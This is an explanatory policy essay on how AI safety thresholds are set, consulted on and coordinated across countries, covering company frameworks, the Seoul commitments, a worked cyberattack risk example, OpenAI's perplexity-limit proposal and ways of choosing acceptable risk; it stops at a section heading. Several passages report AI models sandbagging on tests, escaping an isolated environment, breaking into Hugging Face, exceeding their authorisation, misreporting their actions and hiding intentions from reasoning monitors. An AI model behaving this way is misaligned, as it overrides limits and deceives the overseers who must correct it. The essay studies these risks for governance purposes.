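# Setting AI safety thresholds with public input, and coordinating them across borders

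## What a safety threshold is and why it concerns other countries

A safety threshold for artificial intelligence is a level, set in advance, at which a developer or a government must stop, add safeguards or seek approval before taking an AI system any further. The term applies mainly to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a court judgment and explaining a chemical reaction. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the British government's definition of frontier AI once referred to "today's most advanced models" and later dropped the word "today's", so an ageing model now falls out of the category without anyone amending the text.

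Thresholds of this sort are already part of most people's lives. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a workshop that the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and the UK AI Security Institute held at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, gives the example of deciding how many hot days make a heatwave. Nothing physical changes on the day the count reaches the official number, but setting the number in advance lets hospitals and employers know what they will have to do, and when. Another reason to set AI thresholds early is that, as Koessler and colleagues argue, a company that has just paid to train a model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable.

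### Risk, and four ways to limit it

Risk combines the probability of a harm over some period with its severity, which can be measured in deaths, injuries, money or something harder to count. Multiplying the two gives an average, which is useful but doesn't distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones. A yearly chance of one in 100 of an accident that kills 100 people comes to one expected death a year, and so does a yearly chance of one in 10,000 of an accident that kills 10,000. Many people would still find the second worse. Regulators who limit fatalities more often set several pairs of probability and severity than a single pair, according to Koessler and colleagues, and this lets them treat rare disasters separately from frequent small accidents.

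Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a society or organisation is willing to accept for the benefits it expects. A threshold expresses that tolerance as a limit, which people set in four ways.

A risk threshold limits the probability of a given harm over a given time. In aviation, for example, American regulators hold that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues imagine a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a set amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

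A capability threshold is the level of ability at which an AI model requires extra precautions. Under European Union law, an electric bicycle similarly counts as a kind of moped if its motor keeps pushing above 25 kilometres an hour. An AI company might promise to tighten security and add constant monitoring once its model can give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon.

A compute threshold limits how much computation a developer uses to train a model. Traffic law has an equivalent in the traditional limit of 50 cubic centimetres on a moped's engine. Engine size is not harmful in itself, but an inspector can check it easily, and bigger engines tend to go faster. The EU's AI Act uses a figure of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) to identify general-purpose models whose developers have additional duties. Koessler and colleagues regard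 training compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk, suitable as a first filter but not for deciding whether a model may go ahead.

A red line prohibits a behaviour or use, whatever its benefits. For example, racing on a public road is illegal even for a skilled driver in a safe car. The AI Act prohibits some uses of AI in this way, including certain forms of "social scoring" (rating people by their behaviour).

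The labels in company documents are a poor guide to the kind of threshold being used, so it is safer to check the unit in which the threshold is stated. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for instance, used the term "risk thresholds" for limits that the company had defined by capability, with no probability attached.

### The promises made in Seoul

AI companies began to publish protocols for severe risks in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had promised to publish such protocols under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group included American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, as well as Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, Samsung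 and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company agreed to set out the thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless it had adequately reduced them. It would check whether a model had crossed or was approaching a threshold, explain how it had chosen the thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. If no safeguard could bring the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. It would publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

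That is a substantial promise, but the companies made it voluntarily, and it leaves nearly every judgement to them. Each company sets its own thresholds and assesses whether the remaining risk falls below them. Outsiders may advise and observe, but the text gives them no power to overrule the company. Its risk assessments "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", for instance by independent testers or its home government. Its thresholds should draw on input from trusted actors, including the home government as appropriate, and it should share with such actors the details that it cannot publish. Each company should also explain "how, if at all," it involves governments, civil society, academics and the public in assessing its risks and its framework, so a company that does not involve the public can comply by saying so. The document defines the home government as that of the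 country where the company has its headquarters. It names no other country's government, though "trusted actors" could include one.

Four more companies had joined by March 2025, and by then twelve had published a policy, on METR's count.

Governments made their own declaration on 22 May. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 nations and a representative of the European Union wrote that they planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI would be severe without appropriate safeguards. They described two such dangers in some detail: a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission. China attended the ministers' meetings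 but did not join the agreement, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported. (So a Chinese company made the corporate promise while its government stayed out of the other one.)

The host UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, made the declaration sound firmer than it was. It presented the declaration as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, but the ministers wrote only that they had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. The ministers also referred to "severe" risks, whereas the companies had referred to "intolerable" ones. Calling a risk intolerable goes beyond describing the danger to judging it unacceptable, and only the companies undertook to make that judgment. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial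 Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reads the ministers' declaration more generously, as a sign that governments wanted to challenge limits the industry had set for itself. That may be right, but nine months later participants at the Paris workshop were still asking how to measure against a threshold and what anyone should do when a developer crosses one.

### How likely is it, and how much is too much?

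Setting a safety threshold requires answering two questions. The first is how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, which is a question of fact even when nobody can answer it well. The second is how much of that harm is too much, given the benefits, which no measurement can settle.

Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company whose release of a model might bring a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the model's help. Even if every expert agreed on that figure, it would not settle whether the company should release the model. Someone who expects the model to speed up the search for a cancer drug may accept the risk, and someone who expects no benefit may reject it, without either being wrong about the biology.

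This is why only the second question calls for public judgement. Expertise helps people estimate the likelihood of harm, and a poll of people who have never worked with a pathogen reveals little about how hard one is to grow. Expertise does not give specialists the same advantage in deciding how much risk is acceptable. A virologist's view of how much danger a cheaper medicine is worth deserves the same weight as a bus driver's, since an accident could harm them both. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds", and that society needs to discuss the level it will accept. For the slower, society-wide harms, Raman and colleagues propose a similar division of labour: researchers and civil society evaluate severity, regulators decide how much harm is acceptable, and developers make sure their models stay within that limit.

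In practice the two questions are hard to separate. Before anyone can estimate harms, someone has to choose which ones to count, and that choice is a value judgement. Participants in the Paris workshop warned that putting a number on a threshold can hide how much of it rests on values. A capability threshold hides even more, and Raman and colleagues observe that such thresholds encode a tolerance for risk implicitly. For example, a company that will release a model that helps trained biologists, but not one that helps novices, has decided, without stating a probability, how much danger the world should accept.

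Koessler and colleagues call AI risk estimates "highly unreliable", which limits what the public can usefully decide today. There seems little point in asking citizens whether a 0.01% risk is acceptable if nobody can tell whether the risk is 0.01% or 1%. But how to act when an estimate may be wrong by a factor of a hundred is itself a value question, so unreliable estimates are not a reason to hand the decision back to experts. Koessler and colleagues list this question among the trade-offs that whoever sets the level has to face, along with the balance of harm against benefit and the cost of safeguards. Raman and colleagues choose to err on the side of safety. That is defensible, but it is a preference, and people who badly want the benefits might choose differently.

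### When the risk crosses a border

Everything so far would apply to a country with no neighbours. But AI activity in one country can harm people in another or put them at risk. This is called cross-border spillover, and it complicates setting a safety threshold.

Suppose a company in country A builds a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. A's government consults its citizens carefully, and they accept a small yearly chance of a serious attack because the company brings jobs and its model makes their own firms more productive. A criminal in country B then uses the model to shut down hospitals in country C. The patients in C had no say in the consultation and may not have shared in the benefits. A's threshold was democratic and well informed, but it imposed a risk on people in C that was theirs to accept or refuse.

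The benefits of AI spread unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reports that more than half of the population uses AI in some countries, while the share probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But someone can use AI to attack a hospital that does not use it. The people who bear a given risk can therefore be quite different from the people whose gains would justify it, and an average over both groups hides this difference.

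As of late 2026, companies still set most of the thresholds that determine whether a model is released. Bengio and colleagues found in February that most risk-management initiatives were voluntary, that company frameworks typically had no explicit quantitative risk thresholds (unlike practice in aviation or nuclear power), and that no established mechanism existed for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. The AI Act and California's SB 53, which requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents, have begun to regulate this area, but neither a compute figure nor a duty to disclose shows how much risk the public accepts. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a parliamentary report of 18 November, lists ten gaps, starting with "Define the harms and acceptable risks" and including, further down,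 a power to stop dangerous activity. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, objects that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, planned to tell a parliamentary committee on 30 November that elected governments must shape AI's future, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Even if they do, people in country C have no vote in the countries where the large developers have their headquarters.

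Someone who has to set or judge a threshold has five things to do, in order. The first is to choose the measure, because "one in a million" means nothing until it is clear what is being counted and over what period. The second is to propose a level, with reasons and an estimate of what it would cost. The third is to consult the public, since people can weigh a specific trade-off much better than a general worry. Fourth, somebody with authority has to decide and make the decision binding on developers who would rather ignore it. Coordination with other countries comes last, because a government can hardly ask others to match a limit it does not have, though it may well have to revise the level in light of what they will accept.

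## Choosing what the threshold measures

Ideally a threshold would measure harm, but nobody can measure harm that has not happened yet. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to choose a proxy: the computation used to build a model, the model's abilities, or an estimate of the risk. The proxies that are easiest to measure are the least informative about harm.

Training compute is the easiest of these measures to apply. A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, and a figure in floating-point operations is hard to dispute. But compute is linked to harm only indirectly. Koessler and colleagues trace the link through "scaling laws", the observed tendency of models to become more capable as developers train them with more computation. Capability then leads to harm only in combination with other factors, such as how many people want to do damage,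 how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. The link between compute and capability also changes whenever engineers learn to get better results from the same computation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes a METR staff member, speaking personally, who thinks such efficiency gains make up a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. A developer can therefore produce a dangerous model that falls below the threshold without trying to evade it.

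Capability is closer to harm, and developers can test for it by giving a model tasks. But a test shows only what the testers could get the model to do at the time, and better tools or a little extra training may get more out of it later. A model may also perform below its ability when it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. A model's failure at a dangerous task is therefore weaker evidence about its capability than a success.

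Estimated risk is the closest measure of the harm a threshold is meant to limit. It allows one unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, for dangers as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it leaves developers free to choose their own safeguards. But somebody has to produce the estimate, and Koessler and colleagues warn that under a risk threshold, a company that must stay below 1% has an incentive to arrive at an artificially low figure such as 0.9%.

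### From a tolerated risk to a test

They propose using a risk threshold to set the capability threshold, then relying mainly on the capability threshold for decisions. All the numbers in the following cyberattack example are invented.

Suppose a regulator rules that releasing a model must not raise the yearly probability of a criminal cyberattack costing at least $500 million by more than one percentage point. This limit is the risk threshold, and the public's tolerance for risk helps determine it.

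The next step is to build a risk model, which maps the routes from an AI model's abilities to the harm. Suppose 40 criminal groups attempt an attack on this scale each year. To succeed, a group has to find a software flaw that the victim does not know about (a 5% chance without the new AI model), use it to get into a large network (20%), and do its damage before the defenders stop it (5%). Multiplying the three gives each attempt a 0.05% chance of success, so the chance that at least one of the 40 succeeds in a year is about 2%.

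The regulator can now work backwards from the rule to the capability threshold. The rule allows about 3% a year, or roughly 0.075% per attempt. If the AI model helps only with finding flaws, it breaches the rule once it raises a group's chance of finding one from 5% to about 7.5%.

To test for this, the developer might recruit teams about as skilled as the criminals, give half of them the AI model, and count how often each half finds a new flaw. With 100 attempts on each side, the gap between five successes and seven or eight could easily be luck. Detecting a difference that size reliably would take about 1,500 attempts on each side. Few developers will run that many, so a sensible one would act well before the measured figure reached 7.5%.

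The last step is to decide whether the developer may release the model. Suppose the tests put the figure at 9%. The yearly risk would be 3.5%, so the model could not be released as it stands. The developer could add identity checks and monitoring that keep 30 of the 40 groups from using the model, which would lower the risk to 2.4%.

| Case (invented numbers) | Chance that a group finds a flaw | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Yearly chance of at least one such attack |
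|---|---|---|---|
| No new AI model | 5% | 0.05% | 2.0% |
| At the capability threshold | 7.5% | 0.075% | 3.0% |
| Model as tested | 9% | 0.09% | 3.5% |
| Model as tested, 30 groups blocked | 9% for 10 groups, 5% for 30 | 0.09% or 0.05% | 2.4% |

The calculation is simple, but its inputs are uncertain. Assuming 80 criminal groups instead of 40 lowers the capability threshold from about 7.5% to 6.3%. Koessler and colleagues suggest using this kind of sensitivity analysis, along with data on near misses and small-scale harm, to see how much the threshold depends on guesses.

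Leaving a route to harm out of a risk model is a worse problem than getting a number in it wrong. The example assumes that people in 40 groups carry out most of each attack. An AI model that carried out the whole attack alone could raise all three percentages and multiply the number of attempts, and a threshold for flaw-finding alone would be in the wrong place. Koessler and colleagues accept that complete risk models are extremely difficult to build for a general-purpose technology, and propose starting with a few key scenarios. This is partly why they want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them.

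### What happened when a model crossed a line

The large developers have mostly started in the middle of this chain, with capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, both from 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, set out dangerous capabilities and called for extra safeguards once a model reached them. Anthropic's policy, for instance, matched specific capabilities to specific safety measures. Koessler and colleagues found that the companies considered routes to harm, but mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster and seldom how likely that was. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because criminals may have no access to the model or defences may have improved, and it can also hide how lax a threshold is.

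On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework, the first OpenAI model to do so. In plain language, this means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The risk model above does not hold for a model like this. The plain-language definition gives no probability or amount of damage, so an outsider cannot work out from it how much risk OpenAI was prepared to accept.

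The crossing triggered stronger safeguards but did not cancel the release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after Astra had come near the Critical level, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. (In July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.) The added cost suggests OpenAI was tightening its practice, but it is still awkward for a company to rewrite its thresholds while its own model is crossing one.

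The Business Times' *OpenAI scraps debut of AI model as it sets new guardrails* reported at the end of September that OpenAI had withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after one of them reached the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. Both decisions were about how a model behaved, so a capability threshold would have caught neither problem. A check made only before release would also have come too late for the second.

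OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it posted on 18 November 2026, describes a safety review before a model passes from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee the decisions. By late November the company was selling a further version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi considered the model "pretty misaligned", meaning that it pursued goals its users did not intend.

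### Marking the frameworks

These documents matter beyond the companies that write them, because Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now refer to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) assesses what twelve of them commit their companies to do. The assessors, from the nonprofit SaferAI, based 65 weighted criteria on risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The assessors scored every company on every criterion and published a reason for each of the 780 scores.

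Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, even a qualitative one. An implicit tolerance can loosen without outsiders noticing. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers that nobody has yet listed.

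Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks with a design in which a company first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. The company then pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for safeguards. If the model reaches a set level of danger, the safeguards must meet the corresponding standard, and if they cannot, the company pauses. The frameworks often outlined such a rule but weakened it with phrases like "may consider" at the point where the company would have to stop. In some revisions, companies had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

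The scores measure what a company commits to in a document, which may differ from what it does, and they depend more on whether a commitment is present than on how good it is. Anthropic's 34% therefore doesn't measure how safe its models are. The scoring also involves judgement, and the ideal behind the criteria comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, one of the assessors. The scores predate OpenAI's 2026 changes.

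A more useful figure is 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best practice among the twelve on each criterion. Companies could therefore close much of the shortfall without any scientific breakthrough. The gap is widest in governance, where the best practices together score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Companies could appoint an executive in charge of risk now, but even the best of them have only partly worked out how to measure the risk, and the best practices for analysing it together score only 39%.

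### Added to what?

The rule in the cyberattack example limited the increase in risk, not the total risk. That increase is called marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline, such as the tools people already have. A good argument for measuring marginal risk is that if criminals can already download an equally capable tool, holding back a new model gives up its benefits and prevents very little harm.

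Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and they warn that this baseline could weaken standards across the industry over time. In the invented example, the yearly chance of a major attack starts at 2%, and company A releases a model that adds 0.9 percentage points, which is within the limit. Company B then counts A's model among the tools that criminals already have, so it starts from 2.9% and adds another 0.9 points. After five such releases, every company has obeyed the rule, but the chance is 6.5%, a level nobody decided was acceptable.

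B could also use the baseline to justify weak safeguards, by arguing that its model adds no risk because it can do nothing that A's cannot. That may be true at the time, but if A later tightens its controls, criminals can switch to B's model.

A threshold can avoid most of this drift by specifying a dated baseline, such as "the tools available on 1 January 2026", and by capping the total risk as well as each increase. However, once earlier releases have used up the allowance, the next company may have to hold back a model no riskier than those already on sale, which hurts that company without helping its customers. Somebody also has to track the total risk across companies, including foreign ones, since a model released abroad raises the baseline just as much.

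### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

Rivals were on OpenAI's mind too when it proposed common limits on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman complained of making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers kept to comparable standards. They cited the September pause, which they said had come at a real competitive cost. (Anthropic had delayed the start of training for new models by six weeks, though it said that this had nothing to do with security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch.)

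Altman and Brockman propose two principles. The first is to limit how much more intelligent than people superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) can become, though the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI favours using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set those thresholds.

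Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Testers run it on text that it did not see in training and note the probability, p, that it gave to each token that really did come next. Over N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N

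and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A lower score means better prediction. Zero would mean that the model foresaw every token with certainty, which no model could do with real text.

The figures come from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be around 50%, but writes that he does not know what they will be.

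That admission is the best reason both to use perplexity and to distrust it. A capability test catches only the dangers someone thought to test for, a gap Stelling and colleagues found in nearly every framework. Perplexity could signal that a model has moved beyond what is familiar before anyone knows what dangers it might pose. It also reflects efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses. But no risk model connects 0.70 to any particular harm, so a limit there would be a precaution that isn't based on an estimate of risk.

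A bigger problem is that the score can miss gains from later training. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining) and then train it further to be useful, for instance to reason step by step before answering. Pachocki acknowledges that this reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. On OpenAI's own graph, as thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same although almost three years separate them. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. A developer that reached a perplexity limit could also deliberately shift its effort to later training and keep improving its models, so the "other evaluations" would have to detect many of the gains.

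The choice of measure also affects who can check the number. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explained that OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it kept out of training. According to InfoCom, outsiders cannot verify the scores. They also cannot easily compare scores between companies, because developers train on different data and divide text into tokens differently.

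Microsoft has shown that comparison is possible under special conditions. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same test text, divided into tokens in the same way, and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies might report bits per byte, which measures prediction error per byte of text and so removes the effect of differences between tokens. Companies would still need a common test. If they published the test text, it could end up in training data and make later scores look better than they should, but if they kept it secret, the public could not check the results. An independent body could hold the text and run the tests itself, but OpenAI's proposal does not include one.

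OpenAI wants the first threshold to make going further conditional on monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes "I will cheat on this test" in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing the thought down. Pachocki suggests that developers might have to wait for a successor to today's monitors, which read that written reasoning. Monitorability makes sense as a first condition because OpenAI reports that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. But it is difficult to test. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated, and a model that hides its intentions well could look much like one that has nothing to hide. A model that its developer can easily monitor may also be just as dangerous as any other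 if someone steals it.

Other developers have given partial support. In a statement that thezvi quotes, Suleyman backed OpenAI's openness and committed Microsoft to sharing its scores on a common test, but not to a limit. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove accuracy. Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests, according to thezvi. He called on the company to publish its own scores but noted that, as a newly listed company, it has legal reasons to keep quiet until 14 December. OpenAI has not settled who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. He and Brockman write that society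 must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they do not suggest a level for society to accept or refuse.

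## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Altman and Brockman did not specify what level of risk is acceptable. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants have been setting such levels for decades. They can look at the risks people already run, ask people what they would accept, weigh costs against benefits, or borrow a limit from another industry. All four methods have problems when applied to AI, but parts of each are still useful.

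### What people do and what they say

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on commercial nuclear power, used accident statistics to estimate how much risk society tolerates. His method, revealed preference, treats what people do as evidence of what they accept. If millions of people drive, they presumably find the death rate on the roads tolerable in return for getting around. Starr concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those that others impose on them, such as the electricity supply. He also found that they accept more risk when the benefit is larger.

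Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, report the limits that Starr recommended for nuclear power. The upper bound was about one death a year per 10,000 people, comparable to the risks of routine living. His design target was far lower, at about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. (The passage they quote gives this target both as 10<sup>-8</sup> and as 0.1 deaths per million people, which differ by a factor of ten.)

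Very little of this applies to AI. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but that does not show how much risk of catastrophe they would accept, because giving up the chatbot would not protect them from one. They also could not have weighed a risk that specialists cannot estimate. Starr's distinction between chosen and imposed risks is still useful. The hospital patients in country C, whom a criminal attacked using another country's model, did not choose the risk, so the stricter standard applies to them.

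Starr also thought that technologists in a democracy should do no more than quantify the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of going beyond that by using an arms race with China and "speculative 'existential' risks" to justify risk tolerances that nobody debated. The charge about the arms race is easier to support, since fear of extinction is usually a reason for stricter limits.

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues used a more direct method, called expressed preference. They asked a group of people in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, and to say how risky each could be and still be acceptable. For most of the items, people wanted less risk than they thought they faced. This is a problem for Starr's method, because it means that people live with many risks they don't accept. The Oregon group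 did agree with Starr that a bigger benefit justifies a bigger risk, and that people should have more protection from risks they have not chosen.

Asking people what risk they would accept (expressed preference) suits AI better than inferring it from the risks they accepted in the past, because people can give a view on a danger that has no history. But such surveys, including polls about AI, have two problems. Respondents can demand near-zero risk without saying which benefits, such as a new medicine, they would give up for it. And few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between a risk of 1 in 100,000 and one of 1 in 10 million.

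### Putting a price on the harm

Cost-benefit analysis converts harms and benefits into one unit, usually money. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, valued preventing one death at about £1 million in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its 2001 account of how it makes decisions. By 2008 the figure was about £1.65 million, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn guide for inspectors of major chemical sites. The figure comes from the appraisal of road schemes. It represents what society will pay to lower many people's risk slightly, so that on average one fewer of them dies, rather than what any one person's life is worth.

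A strength of the method is that it counts the lives lost by waiting. Suppose a new AI model would save 5,000 lives a year by speeding up drug research, and its developer wants six more months to improve the safeguards. About 2,500 people would die during the delay whom the model would have saved. If the developer fears an accident that would kill a million people, the delay is worthwhile provided that it cuts the chance of that accident by more than 0.25 percentage points. All of these inputs are guesses, but they are stated openly, so someone who thinks the model would save only 500 lives a year can see how much that changes the answer.

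Suppose the accident is human extinction. Eight billion deaths at £1.65 million each come to £13,200 trillion. A one-in-10,000 chance of extinction then counts as 800,000 expected deaths, or about £1.3 trillion. On this reasoning, an AI system that added 2% to the world's output for one year would justify the risk. Few people would accept that conclusion, and the disagreement is over where the reasoning goes wrong.

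The price road planners put on a life is one candidate for deciding how much risk is acceptable, but it describes a small change in risk within a society that survives and benefits from the money it saved. If everyone dies, nobody benefits, so multiplying that price by eight billion has no clear meaning.

The sum also leaves out everyone who would have lived later. Counting them could make the loss many thousands of times larger, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of it would outweigh any ordinary benefit. But the same multiplication applies to every other threat to humanity, so an AI system that slightly lowered the risk of a civilisation-ending pandemic would be worth almost any lesser danger it created. The result depends on a moral view about future people and on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate.

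HSE objects on more practical grounds that a test that only balances costs and benefits sets no upper bound on risk. It believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept, "however small the likelihood". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) goes further and argues that the probability of some harms must be zero. It notes that every industry it reviewed combines probabilities with at least some absolute rules.

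A literal limit of zero risk is unusable, because no one can show that an ambitious project has no chance of ending badly. An absolute rule about design works better. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the example of a safety goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". A version for AI might be that no single safeguard failure may be enough to give a stranger working instructions for causing a pandemic, which an inspector could check. Cost-benefit analysis can then help choose among options within the limit, but it can't determine where the limit should be.

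### Borrowing a limit

CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a think-tank study of the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk. Copying the levels already accepted for reactors and aircraft would be a shortcut for AI, but they are expressed in different units, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

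| Setting | Limit | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear power, member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 a year | One person's chance of death |
| UK workers | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year | One person's chance of death |
| US civil aviation | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight-hour | A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing |
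| UK major industrial site | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year | An accident that kills 50 or more people |

Units can differ even within one industry. HSE states the public limit as a person's risk per year, whereas Koessler and colleagues report the nuclear version per plant-year. The two are equivalent for someone who lives near one plant, but someone who lives near two could face more risk than the per-person limit allows, even if each plant meets its own limit.

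The aviation limit is one catastrophe per billion hours of flight, rather than a limit on any particular person's risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts it to one catastrophe in 114,155 years for a single plane flying continuously. For a fleet that flies 100 million hours a year, it comes to one every ten years. AI has no natural equivalent of the flight-hour. If the limit were one catastrophic answer in a billion, a chatbot that answers a billion questions a day could average one a day, though the limit sounds as strict as aviation's.

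The nuclear limits have a different weakness, which is that they were meant for the few people who live close to a hazard, whereas AI exposes everyone. If all of Britain's roughly 68 million people faced a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, about 6,800 would die each year. Even the "broadly acceptable" level would mean about 68 deaths a year in Britain and 8,000 worldwide.

Copying a limit can also mean copying a number that the industry rarely comes near. HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite" because it derived them for the activities that are hardest to control. British construction workers had a yearly risk of death of 1 in 21,438 in 1999/2000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. An AI company that aimed for the limit would therefore accept much more risk than is normal in practice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets its goal relative to background risk instead of using a fixed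 number. According to the blog post *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a plant should add less than 0.1% to the background risk of early death or cancer.

Some people would rather compare AI with the humans it replaces, and accept a system that makes no more mistakes than an average doctor or driver. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Another reason for caution is that all copies of a model may make the same mistake at the same time, which is unlikely among individual doctors.

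In *Responsible Scaling*, a report for the research institute IAPS, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) drew on other industries' tolerances for events that kill at least 1,000 people, and concluded that Anthropic's thresholds at the time should probably be lower. They also wanted companies to state in absolute terms how much risk they add to a baseline. Doubling a one-in-a-billion risk adds far less danger than raising a 1-in-20 risk by a tenth, although doubling sounds worse.

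### ALARP and its three zones

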